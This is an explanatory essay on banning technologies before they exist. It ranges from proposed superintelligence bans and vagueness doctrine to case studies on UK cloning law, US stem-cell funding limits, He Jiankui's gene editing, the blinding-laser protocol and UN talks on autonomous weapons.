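# Banning AI capabilities before they exist, and how such bans could be enforced

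## What a ban on a future capability is, and what it takes to bind anyone

A preemptive ban forbids a capability or a use of technology before it exists or comes into practical use. Legislatures have written such bans on human cloning, and governments have agreed on one against blinding laser weapons. In 2026 members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament put forward bills to ban artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. Neither is close to becoming law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British one, which is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely succeed.

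*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of the American bill they sponsor, applies the ban to any system that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", cognitive abilities at or above the human level over a broad range of tasks. An AI company that must decide today whether to train a model it expects to finish next year has no finished model to test. Its engineers know the design and the training data, but they cannot reliably predict from these what the model will be able to do.

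A wrong guess could lead to prison, for up to 20 years in some cases, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Small differences in wording would affect what the bill covers. The sponsors' summary speaks of capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones, while Cappelletti's news story paraphrases the bill as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A model that equalled people would meet only the first description. It is also unclear how close current AI is to the threshold. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released a model named Astra. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that equals human reasoning.

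### Four forms of advance prohibition

The American bill bans the capability itself. Drafters can extend such a ban to precursors, which are earlier, easier-to-observe abilities that may lead to the forbidden one. Sanders and Casar's "precursor characteristics" include the capacity to deceive humans and a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

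Lawmakers can instead attach duties to something measurable that tends to accompany the capability. For AI, they usually choose the amount of computing used in training. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an American bill that covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will do.

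A company can also make a conditional promise about its own conduct. OpenAI, for example, has a published rule for models that reach a capability level it calls Critical. A company that makes such a promise also decides whether the condition has been met, unless a statute or contract gives someone else a say.

Finally, a court can issue an order that covers future conduct. A judge might forbid a defendant and associates not yet identified to use any present or future AI tool to copy a particular author's books. An order this broad is called an omnibus injunction. People who disobey an injunction risk punishment for contempt of court, so the order takes effect when the judge signs it, at least against people who know of it and whom the court can reach.

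### Acting early while knowing little

Governments have mostly regulated technology after harm has occurred (ex post). Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that waiting for harm may be fatal with AI, because societies can recover from an air disaster or a financial crisis but might not recover from a system more intelligent than people in general. They therefore favor acting before harm occurs (ex ante).

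The difficulty of acting in advance has been a standard topic since 1980, when the British historian of science David Collingridge described it as a dilemma. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms will be while they can still change the technology. They can change it easily early on, but its effects show only after firms have built products and customers have adjusted their habits. By then, those firms and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge on the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

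Some attempts to control technology have succeeded, although this, taken literally, would make them all futile. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, covers several decades of such attempts. A new industrial process may emit familiar pollutants, in which case regulators know roughly what to limit. Nobody could calculate the risks of nuclear power or civil aviation well in advance, but a modest number of competent organisations ran the reactors and the aircraft, and regulators could insist on several layers of protection. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, research paused while experts assessed the danger. That pause was comparatively easy to arrange because the researchers formed a small community and depended heavily on public money.

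The article is less favourable to AI, which it groups with cloning as a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that one name covers a shifting collection of methods and aims. A rule that bans such a technology by name tends either to cover the wrong activities or to stay fixed while researchers work around it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. AI only partly resembles the successful cases. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, so an inspector would know where to look, much as with reactors. But those companies spend private money, so a government cannot stop them by withholding a grant.

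### Precise limits and broad ones

A legislature that decides to act early must still choose how to word the prohibition. Legal scholars distinguish between rules and standards, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates them by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule in advance (ex ante), while a court or an agency sets the content of a standard afterward (ex post), when applying it to something a person has already done.

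*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer in which "Speed Limit 55" is a rule and "drive safely" is a standard. The rule is overinclusive, because some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe, and underinclusive, because some driving below it is dangerous. Lawmakers accept both defects because drivers and police can apply the number without argument.

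Numerical limits become outdated as technology improves, however. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that speed. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and after three increases in 2000, it stood at 85,000 million. By then engineers could link cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit of this kind could have worked, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

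Precise wording can also fail when its drafters wrongly predict which technology people will use. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 contained a detailed scheme for digital tape recorders, which Congress expected to find in every home. Its definitions left out recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early mp3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply to it, and the law was obsolete within six years. An adversary may also seek out such a gap. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to place no nuclear weapons "in orbit". According to the LawAI article, the Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down before completing a circuit. The two countries did not agree on a ban covering that weapon until 1979.

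Broad wording avoids these gaps, but it covers too much or leaves people to guess what it covers. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators noticed that this covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a park rule, "no vehicles", to show why general words cause such disputes. "Vehicle" has a settled core (a car is one) and debatable cases at the edge, such as bicycles and toy cars. Hart could rely on the core because everybody had seen a car. When a statute covers a capability that nobody has built, judges and engineers have no agreed example to reason from.

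One remedy is to let an agency redraw a precise line quickly. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to fall just within the limits and sold them there. The department closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect in less than a week. Such speed is unusual because federal agencies must normally publish a draft and take comments before a rule binds anyone. Mark and Scher doubt that this procedure can keep pace with AI. However, a company planning next year's model cannot rely on a line that officials can move in a week.

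### When a criminal law is too vague

In the United States, a law that is too vague may be unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) describes two tests that courts derive from this requirement. Under the fair-notice test, a criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. Under the arbitrary-enforcement test, it must give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to keep them from punishing whomever they like. The Supreme Court regards the second test as more important.

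The computer-crime statute of 1984 shows how a broadly worded ban can lead to arbitrary enforcement. Read literally, it made it a crime to break a website's terms of service or use an office computer for private purposes. Hundreds of millions of Americans did such things, but prosecutors charged only a few. An appeals court rejected the broad reading, writing that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

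Among the Congressional Research Service's examples, the closest precedent for a ban on an AI capability is a drug case. A statute prohibited substances "substantially similar" to controlled ones, and a court found it too vague to apply to certain defendants because scientists had no consensus on whether the substance was chemically analogous. A prosecution over a model that only some researchers called superintelligent would meet the same objection. The Supreme Court has struck down some vague provisions altogether. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it rejected a provision that lengthened sentences for offenders whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court found the phrase hopelessly indeterminate, even though some cases under it would have been easy to decide.

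Still, most vagueness challenges face a high bar. Courts presume that an Act of Congress is valid, read unclear words narrowly where they can, and do not strike down a statute merely because marginal cases are difficult. The Supreme Court also thinks it fair that a person who deliberately goes close to the line should bear the risk of crossing it. A laboratory that announced superintelligence as its goal would probably have a weak claim that it lacked notice, weaker than that of a company that built a strong coding assistant and later found out what else it could do. These predictions are rough. Johnson (2023), in the University of Chicago Law Review, says the usual two-part test "hardly explains the outcomes" of the Supreme Court's vagueness decisions.

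Drafters can strengthen an unclear statute by requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind. If prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, anyone properly convicted had notice. Requiring intent also reduces the number of people prosecutors can choose to charge. These requirements only partly solve the problem, because the definition remains as unclear as before. In addition, a company that never tests its model for the forbidden ability can truthfully say it did not know the model had it. A drafter may try to cover that company through recklessness, which means taking an unjustified risk that one knew of or, in some statutes, should have considered. The "should have considered" version reopens the question of what a careful developer could have foreseen.

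This doctrine does not apply to a company's own promise. No court will strike the promise down for being loosely worded, and the looser the wording, the harder it is for outsiders to show that the company has broken it.

### Lawful work that people give up

An unclear law also affects people who will never be prosecuted. Some give up lawful activity because they fear the law might cover it, which is called a chilling effect. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes the classic description, in which speakers facing a vague statute "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the law's boundary were clear.

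This concern is one reason American courts are more willing to hear challenges to an entire statute when it affects speech. Some AI work counts as speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. They also warn that a government scheme to classify AI research would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Preemptive bans are more open to this objection than most laws because their supporters want them in force before anyone can demonstrate the danger.

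A chilling effect is hard to measure because abandoned work leaves little trace. Researchers don't publish papers about projects they drop, and companies have no reason to announce training runs they decide against. If output in a field falls after a new law, funding or interest may have shifted elsewhere at the same time. The best available method is to compare, for example, similar fields or countries with and without the law. Even then, only the loss of lawful work counts as chilling, since the law was meant to stop the rest. If it is unclear exactly what the law covers, nobody can tell which abandoned projects were lawful.

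### Judging whether a ban worked

To judge any preemptive ban, it helps to ask whether people could tell in advance what it covered, whether anyone could detect a breach, whether anyone made a violator comply, and whether the rule still fit once the technology arrived.

A rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. American exporters could read the supercomputer limit and check their products against it, but for nearly seven years the limit had no useful relation to national security. Detection depends largely on where the evidence is. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but a model's ability becomes visible only when somebody runs the right test or the model uses it.

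Compliance is the easiest of the four to misread. A ban may have produced no prosecutions because people obeyed it, because violators escaped notice, or because the technology never became practical, so a lack of prosecutions does not prove compliance. Showing that the ban itself made a difference requires more specific evidence, such as a company that cancelled a project and gave the law as its reason, or a court that ordered a violator to stop.

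## Human cloning and stem cells: a ban overtaken by a new technique, and a limit whose effects were measured

The birth of the first "test-tube baby" in 1978 led to British law on embryos outside the body. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock studied the issue for two years, and Parliament later passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act made it a crime to create or use an embryo without a licence from a new body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It also banned one method of cloning, with no licence available for any purpose. In that method, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an embryo's cell with one taken from another person or embryo.

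All of this depended on the Act's definition of an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1990 the last four words seemed harmless, because nobody knew how to produce a live human embryo without fertilisation.

### Dolly and the gap in the Act

Dolly the sheep, born at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh in 1996, was made by a different method. The scientists removed the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep, whose genes Dolly shared. This technique, cell nuclear replacement, starts with an egg, so it fell outside the Act's ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell. Because it also involves no fertilisation, the resulting organism might not count as an "embryo" under the Act, in which case anyone in Britain could try to clone a person without permission.

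The government's lawyers advised in 1997 that courts would look to the purpose of the Act and treat cloned embryos as covered. But a former attorney general, a former chairman of the Bar and a member of the Authority all warned that the law did not cover them, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of parliamentary debates.

The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, tested the point in court. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with it in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. He held that a cloned cell did not meet the statutory definition of an embryo, which required one "where fertilisation is complete". He thought the government had a "powerful case", but he followed the definition's literal wording.

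Ministers appealed, and 11 days after the ruling they introduced an emergency bill. An Italian doctor, Severino Antinori, had said he intended to clone a human being, and an American company had just announced that it had made cloned human embryos. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Under the Act, anyone who placed a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" in a woman faced up to ten years in prison.

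The drafters left out the words "cloning" and "cell nuclear replacement". Lord Hunt, the health minister who presented the bill to the House of Lords, said such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. The bill instead depended on two facts that a doctor would know before acting: where the embryo would be placed and whether egg and sperm had produced it. It would therefore cover cloning techniques that nobody had yet thought of, provided they involved no fertilisation.

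Passing a narrow bill quickly had drawbacks, however. Baroness Knight, an opponent of all human cloning, pointed out that the bill did not forbid implanting a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or exporting one to a clinic abroad. She also doubted that it covered an embryo made by fusing a human cell with an animal's egg. Baroness Walmsley, who supported a ban on reproductive cloning, objected that the House had a single day for all stages of the bill and that ministers had not consulted the select committee then studying the subject. The Act also left laboratory research on cloned embryos unregulated until the appeal.

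The Court of Appeal closed that second gap on 18 January 2002, about nine weeks after it opened. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, confirmed the result in March 2003. Nobody is known to have used the gap to attempt a pregnancy, but there is no credible report of a cloned human birth anywhere, even in countries that had no ban.

### How the judges extended the 1990 Act

The government won because the judges read the provision in light of what Parliament enacted it to achieve, an approach called purposive interpretation. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, Lord Bingham wrote that a court that focuses on the details of a statute may neglect its purpose. He added that if judges read every word literally, drafters will feel they must provide explicitly for every possibility. Drafters cannot do this for techniques that do not exist yet.

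He and his colleagues concluded that the phrase "where fertilisation is complete" set when the Act began to protect an embryo. Parliament knew only of embryos made by fertilisation, so it had not been choosing between those and other kinds. It passed the Act to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and an embryo made by cell nuclear replacement is very nearly the same organism as one made by fertilisation.

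The judges claimed only a limited power to apply old statutes to new facts. They adopted a test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in 1981, in a case about whether nurses could take part in a method of abortion unknown when Parliament passed the Abortion Act. Under this test, a court may extend a statute to new facts if they are of the same kind as those Parliament addressed, or if the statute has a clear purpose that the court can fulfil only by extending it. Courts should be slower to do so when an Act was designed to be restrictive, and much slower when the new thing differs in kind from the old. They may not decide for Parliament what it would have done about a problem it never considered. Lord Bingham's example was that an Act about dogs cannot cover cats, but can cover an animal that people have come to regard as a dog since Parliament passed the Act.

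The losing side thought the judges should have applied the same reasoning to the ban. Parliament had banned the only cloning method it knew of, so in their view a reading based on purpose would cover the new method too. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, an article published by the Progress Educational Trust, makes this argument, calling a ban on human cloning "Parliament's clear intention". The judges refused to extend the ban because it concerned the nucleus of an embryo's cell, while cell nuclear replacement uses an egg, and because Parliament in 1990 could not have decided to forbid a technique it had never heard of. Research cloning therefore became lawful with a licence, and in 2004 the Authority granted the first one, to a team in Newcastle.

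The judges extended the definition that brought embryos under regulation, but did not extend the outright prohibition beyond its wording. This is a reason for caution about relying on courts to keep a ban on a future capability up to date.

### Criminal penalties and American courts

The ruling in *Quintavalle* affected criminal liability, because creating an embryo without a licence was an offence, but nobody in the case faced prison. The judges were telling scientists in advance what the law required. A defendant who had already relied on the literal wording would have had a much stronger complaint, because they would have been punished under a meaning that a court supplied later.

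British judges have nevertheless extended criminal statutes in this way. In 1997 the House of Lords held that a man could commit an assault by making silent telephone calls, and that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 included psychiatric illness. In 2005 it dismissed the appeals of men accused of belonging to the Real IRA, although the list of banned organisations named only the IRA. In these cases the new facts were close to the harm Parliament had in mind. Where the law requires a strict reading, judges do not extend a statute to a new product just because it does the same job as the old one. In *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue* (2023), a publisher argued before the UK Supreme Court that digital editions were "newspapers" and so free of value-added tax. It lost because European law required a narrow reading of such exemptions.

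American courts would probably be harder to persuade. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, and stealing one is as harmful as stealing a car, but the Court reasoned that an ordinary reader would think of vehicles that travel on land. Judges who followed that approach would probably have sided with Mr Justice Crane on cloned embryos and left Congress to amend the Act.

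A strict reading of the text can also go against defendants. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the same Court held that the wording of a 1964 ban on sex discrimination protected gay and transgender employees, a result that few people expected in 1964. A drafter writing for American judges should therefore describe the forbidden result in general words and avoid describing the current way of reaching it. If an AI ban defined the forbidden system by today's training methods, a company that found another method could make the Pro-Life Alliance's argument and, with prison terms at stake, might well win.

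In 2008 Parliament replaced the 2001 Act with a rule that nobody may place in a woman anything except a "permitted" embryo, which must come from the fertilisation of an egg by a sperm and must have unaltered DNA. Ministers can make exceptions by regulation for processes that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Because the law now lists what is allowed, a new technique is illegal until someone approves it, and judges don't have to stretch old wording to cover it. The 2008 rule already banned starting a pregnancy with an embryo edited using CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places only in 2012. The drawback is that harmless new techniques must also wait for approval. Parliament could accept that in fertility medicine, where clinics already worked under licence.

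### What the American funding limit did to research

The British cases do not show how much research scientists gave up while the law was uncertain. The best measurements of that kind come from the United States, where President George W. Bush announced a limit on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research in August 2001. Scientists could use federal grants to study existing cell lines, but not to create or study new ones. Private and state funding remained unrestricted. Many researchers had expected broader federal support because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had invited grant applications the year before.

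*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much research the United States lost. It took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report published just before the announcement and counted the later papers that cited them each year to 2007, separating those whose corresponding author worked in the United States from the rest. Because other countries were expanding their science at the time, it made the same count for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also took off in 1998 with an American breakthrough and spread abroad at a similar rate before 2001, but no special funding rule applied to it. Its techniques were different enough that stem-cell scientists could not easily move into it.

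A simplified example with invented figures shows how this comparison, which economists call difference-in-differences, works. Suppose that American stem-cell papers fell from 100 to 50 for every 100 foreign ones, while American papers on RNA interference fell from 100 to 90. Dividing 50 by 90 gives 0.56, so American stem-cell output would be 44% lower than expected from the trend in RNA interference. The statistical model also adjusts for the age of each cited paper and for some papers attracting far more citations than others.

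On this measure, American output was about 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The gap narrowed to an average of 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 the difference between American and foreign output was no longer statistically significant. Comparing stem-cell papers with neighbouring articles in the same journals showed a similar decline and recovery.

Scientists at rich universities recovered first. Output at the top 25 American universities was about 33% below expectations over the period, compared with 46% at other institutions, and it had almost fully recovered after 2003. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised some $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. State governments also promised money, but the first state research grants, from New Jersey, came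 only in December 2005, too late to have started the rebound. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and the number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell below expectations only in 2001.

Some of the effect was inconvenience. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I'm limiting my effort in this field". He had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

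Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the August announcement can explain very little of the drop in 2001. They attribute that drop mainly to uncertainty after the presidential election of 2000, when the new administration put the NIH applications on hold. If they are right, scientists held back before they knew what the rule would be. But the election was settled in December 2000, so with the same delay it would mostly have affected papers from the middle of 2001 onward. Publications fell by half over the whole year, which looks too early for that explanation alone. The count also started at only 16 papers, so chance or some other influence may have contributed.

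The effects of a funding limit are also a poor guide to those of a ban. All the research remained legal, so scientists could continue with private donations, which is largely how the field recovered. A criminal prohibition would have prevented this, and the loss might have been deeper and lasted longer, although work could still have moved abroad. The figures also don't separate research on the approved cell lines, which the government was willing to fund, from research on new lines, which it was not. Only a drop in research on the approved lines would be a chilling effect in the strict sense. The study does establish that a fairly mild and partly permissive rule coincided with a large drop in research in a promising field, and that poorer institutions bore more of the drop.

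### He Jiankui and a rule without penalties

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which most strains of HIV need to infect cells. A third child was born the following year.

China had forbidden this 15 years earlier, in 2003. Technical standards from the health ministry prohibited genetic manipulation of human eggs, sperm and embryos for reproduction, and ethical guidelines on stem-cell research barred scientists from implanting research embryos in a womb. Both rules predated CRISPR editing, but they were clear enough that He could not have seriously doubted what they meant.

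The rules had little force because they were ministry documents with weak sanctions. The guidelines had no penalties of their own. The ministry's regulations on assisted reproduction mainly concerned fertility clinics, and the usual fine for breaking them was at most 30,000 yuan, a little over $4,000. No criminal statute mentioned gene editing.

Enforcement also depended on someone noticing the violation. Investigators in Guangdong province later found that He Jiankui had used a forged ethics approval. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV. Chinese rules barred such men from fertility treatment, so other people took their blood tests for them. A few scientists abroad had heard about the pregnancy, but the authorities acted only after journalists and He himself made the births public.

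Prosecutors then had to find an offence that covered what He had done. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally. According to the state news agency Xinhua, it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The punishment was heavy, but the offence applies only to people without a medical licence, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing could not have been convicted of it.

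China's national legislature closed the gap with an amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021. The amendment makes it a crime for anyone, doctor or not, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The maximum sentence, for the most serious cases, is seven years in prison.

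## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

China's legislature strengthened its ban on gene-edited embryos within a few years of the first breach. No legislature can impose a weapons ban on all countries, so an international ban binds only the states that agree to it. Governments negotiate bans on weapons such as mines and lasers mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add separate agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army was known to have used one in battle. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. They still have no treaty on these weapons, and the technology has meanwhile reached the battlefield.

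### What the laser protocol forbids

The eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy a person's sight, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Protocol IV, which the CCW's members adopted in Vienna in October 1995, forbids members to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapons' combat functions. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China.

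The drafters defined blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that leaves a person seeing worse than 20/200 using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from something a person with normal sight can make out at 200. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so it does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars, which concentrate the beam.

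The protocol also permits armies to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, though these can blind someone who happens to look into the beam. Such incidental blinding is lawful, but members must take feasible precautions against it, including training their troops. Lasers that disable cameras and gunsights are lawful too, as are dazzlers, which temporarily overwhelm a person's vision. A state may also develop, build and store lasers designed to blind people permanently, because the protocol bans only their use and transfer.

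### How close the weapons were

Several armed forces had working laser devices by 1995. The Royal Navy had sent a laser to the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots but never used it there. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. The Army described it as a weapon against enemy optics, but human rights groups warned that it would blind the soldiers using them. Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms maker, was advertising a portable laser called the ZM-87 at trade fairs and listed injury to enemy soldiers' eyes among its uses.

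The US government at first resisted a ban. Its defence secretary, William Perry, reversed that policy in September 1995, and the Army cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the following month. The cancellation is good evidence that the campaign for a ban influenced the Army, but weaker evidence that the treaty itself did, since the United States did not join it until 2009. Norinco reportedly made only about 22 ZM-87s and stopped production around 2000.

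Nobody has confirmed the use of a purpose-built blinding laser in war since then, though there have been suspicious incidents. American officials reported in 2003 that a laser, possibly a ZM-87, had illuminated two of their helicopters near the North Korean border. In 2018 they accused China of causing minor eye injuries to two American airmen in Djibouti, which China denied. A dazzler or a range-finder could have caused either incident, so neither establishes a breach.

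The protocol has no inspectors, and members need not declare their lasers. It has probably held because armies give up little by obeying it. Rifles and artillery already disable soldiers, goggles can block a laser whose wavelength is known, and the exceptions let armies keep the lasers they wanted most. Research on military lasers continued, so the ban does not seem to have deterred much lawful work. A state that blinded many enemy troops would also struggle to hide it, since military doctors would see the burned retinas. These explanations are plausible, but we can't know whether armies would have lost interest in blinding lasers without the protocol.

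### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban as a precedent. CCW members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. At a review conference in 2021, members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

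Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution on the urgency of the problem. A year later it passed resolution 79/62, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 to 5. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one.

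In Geneva, meanwhile, CCW members had given the expert group a narrower task. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft treaty-like language without deciding whether it would become a treaty. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025), a briefing for the New York consultations, he described the text's five parts: a working definition, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility.

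The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to provide this by limiting target types, area, duration and the number of attacks, and by ensuring that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters.

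The group adopted a final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, without some of these details. France listed the limits on self-modification among the missing elements, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

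The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how successive drafts weakened that commitment. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, but the account follows the wording closely. A majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The "protocol" then became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still spoke of negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 the draft had dropped both, and members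 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open.

### One drone under competing definitions

A hypothetical but realistic example illustrates the negotiators' dispute. An army owns attack drones that pilots steer by video. It installs software that lets an operator mark an area on a map and launch a drone, which then searches the area and strikes the first armoured vehicle it recognises. The operator can call the drone back while the radio link works, and a pilot can still fly it by hand.

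| Definition or test | What decides | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| US directive of 2012 | Whether the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Autonomous |
| Chinese position of 2018 | Whether the weapon has all of several features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts | Not autonomous, because the operator can recall it |
| Expert group, December 2025 | Whether an integrated system can identify, select and engage a target without an operator carrying out those tasks | Autonomous |
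| Expert group, September 2026 | Whether the system is capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life | Autonomous, apparently even when a pilot is flying it |
| Design purpose | What the maker built the weapon to do | Arguably not autonomous, because the maker built it for a pilot |
| Red Cross proposal for a ban | Whether anyone designed or uses the weapon to target people directly | Not banned, unless the army sets it to look for soldiers |
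| Meaningful human control | Whether a person understands and limits what the weapon will attack | Depends on the area, the time and who else is there |

The American wording comes from a Defense Department directive, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* describes as the source of the most common definition. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before the armed forces develop or field them.

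The group considered and rejected a test based on what a system was designed for. Before the group adopted the text, In den Bosch confirmed this, according to a United Nations transcript: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." An army therefore cannot exclude the drone from the definition by arguing that it was built for pilots to fly. This is the opposite of Protocol IV, which depends entirely on what a laser was designed for.

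The chair also distinguished between targets that people choose and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. "Armoured vehicles in this area" is a class, so the definition covers the drone. If the operator had picked out one particular column of vehicles, the definition probably wouldn't cover it. That is hard to reconcile with a test of capability, since the drone can still hunt any armoured vehicle when its operator gives it a single column to attack.

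It is also unclear which components belong to the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that the final text no longer requires the components to be "functionally integrated" and covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together". If a distant radar sends a drone a vehicle's position, the radar might count as part of an autonomous weapon and need its own legal review. Sari argues that when a network changes from hour to hour, it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination the definition covers.

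SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the rolling text's definition would not cover AI that recommends targets to a person who then approves the strike. Such a system would fall outside the definition even if an officer approved each recommendation after a few seconds and added almost nothing to the decision.

### The dispute over new rules

In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). Many campaigners and states would also ban any system that operates without meaningful human control, on the moral ground that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Austria also has a practical concern, that without common rules each country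 will interpret the existing law in its own way.

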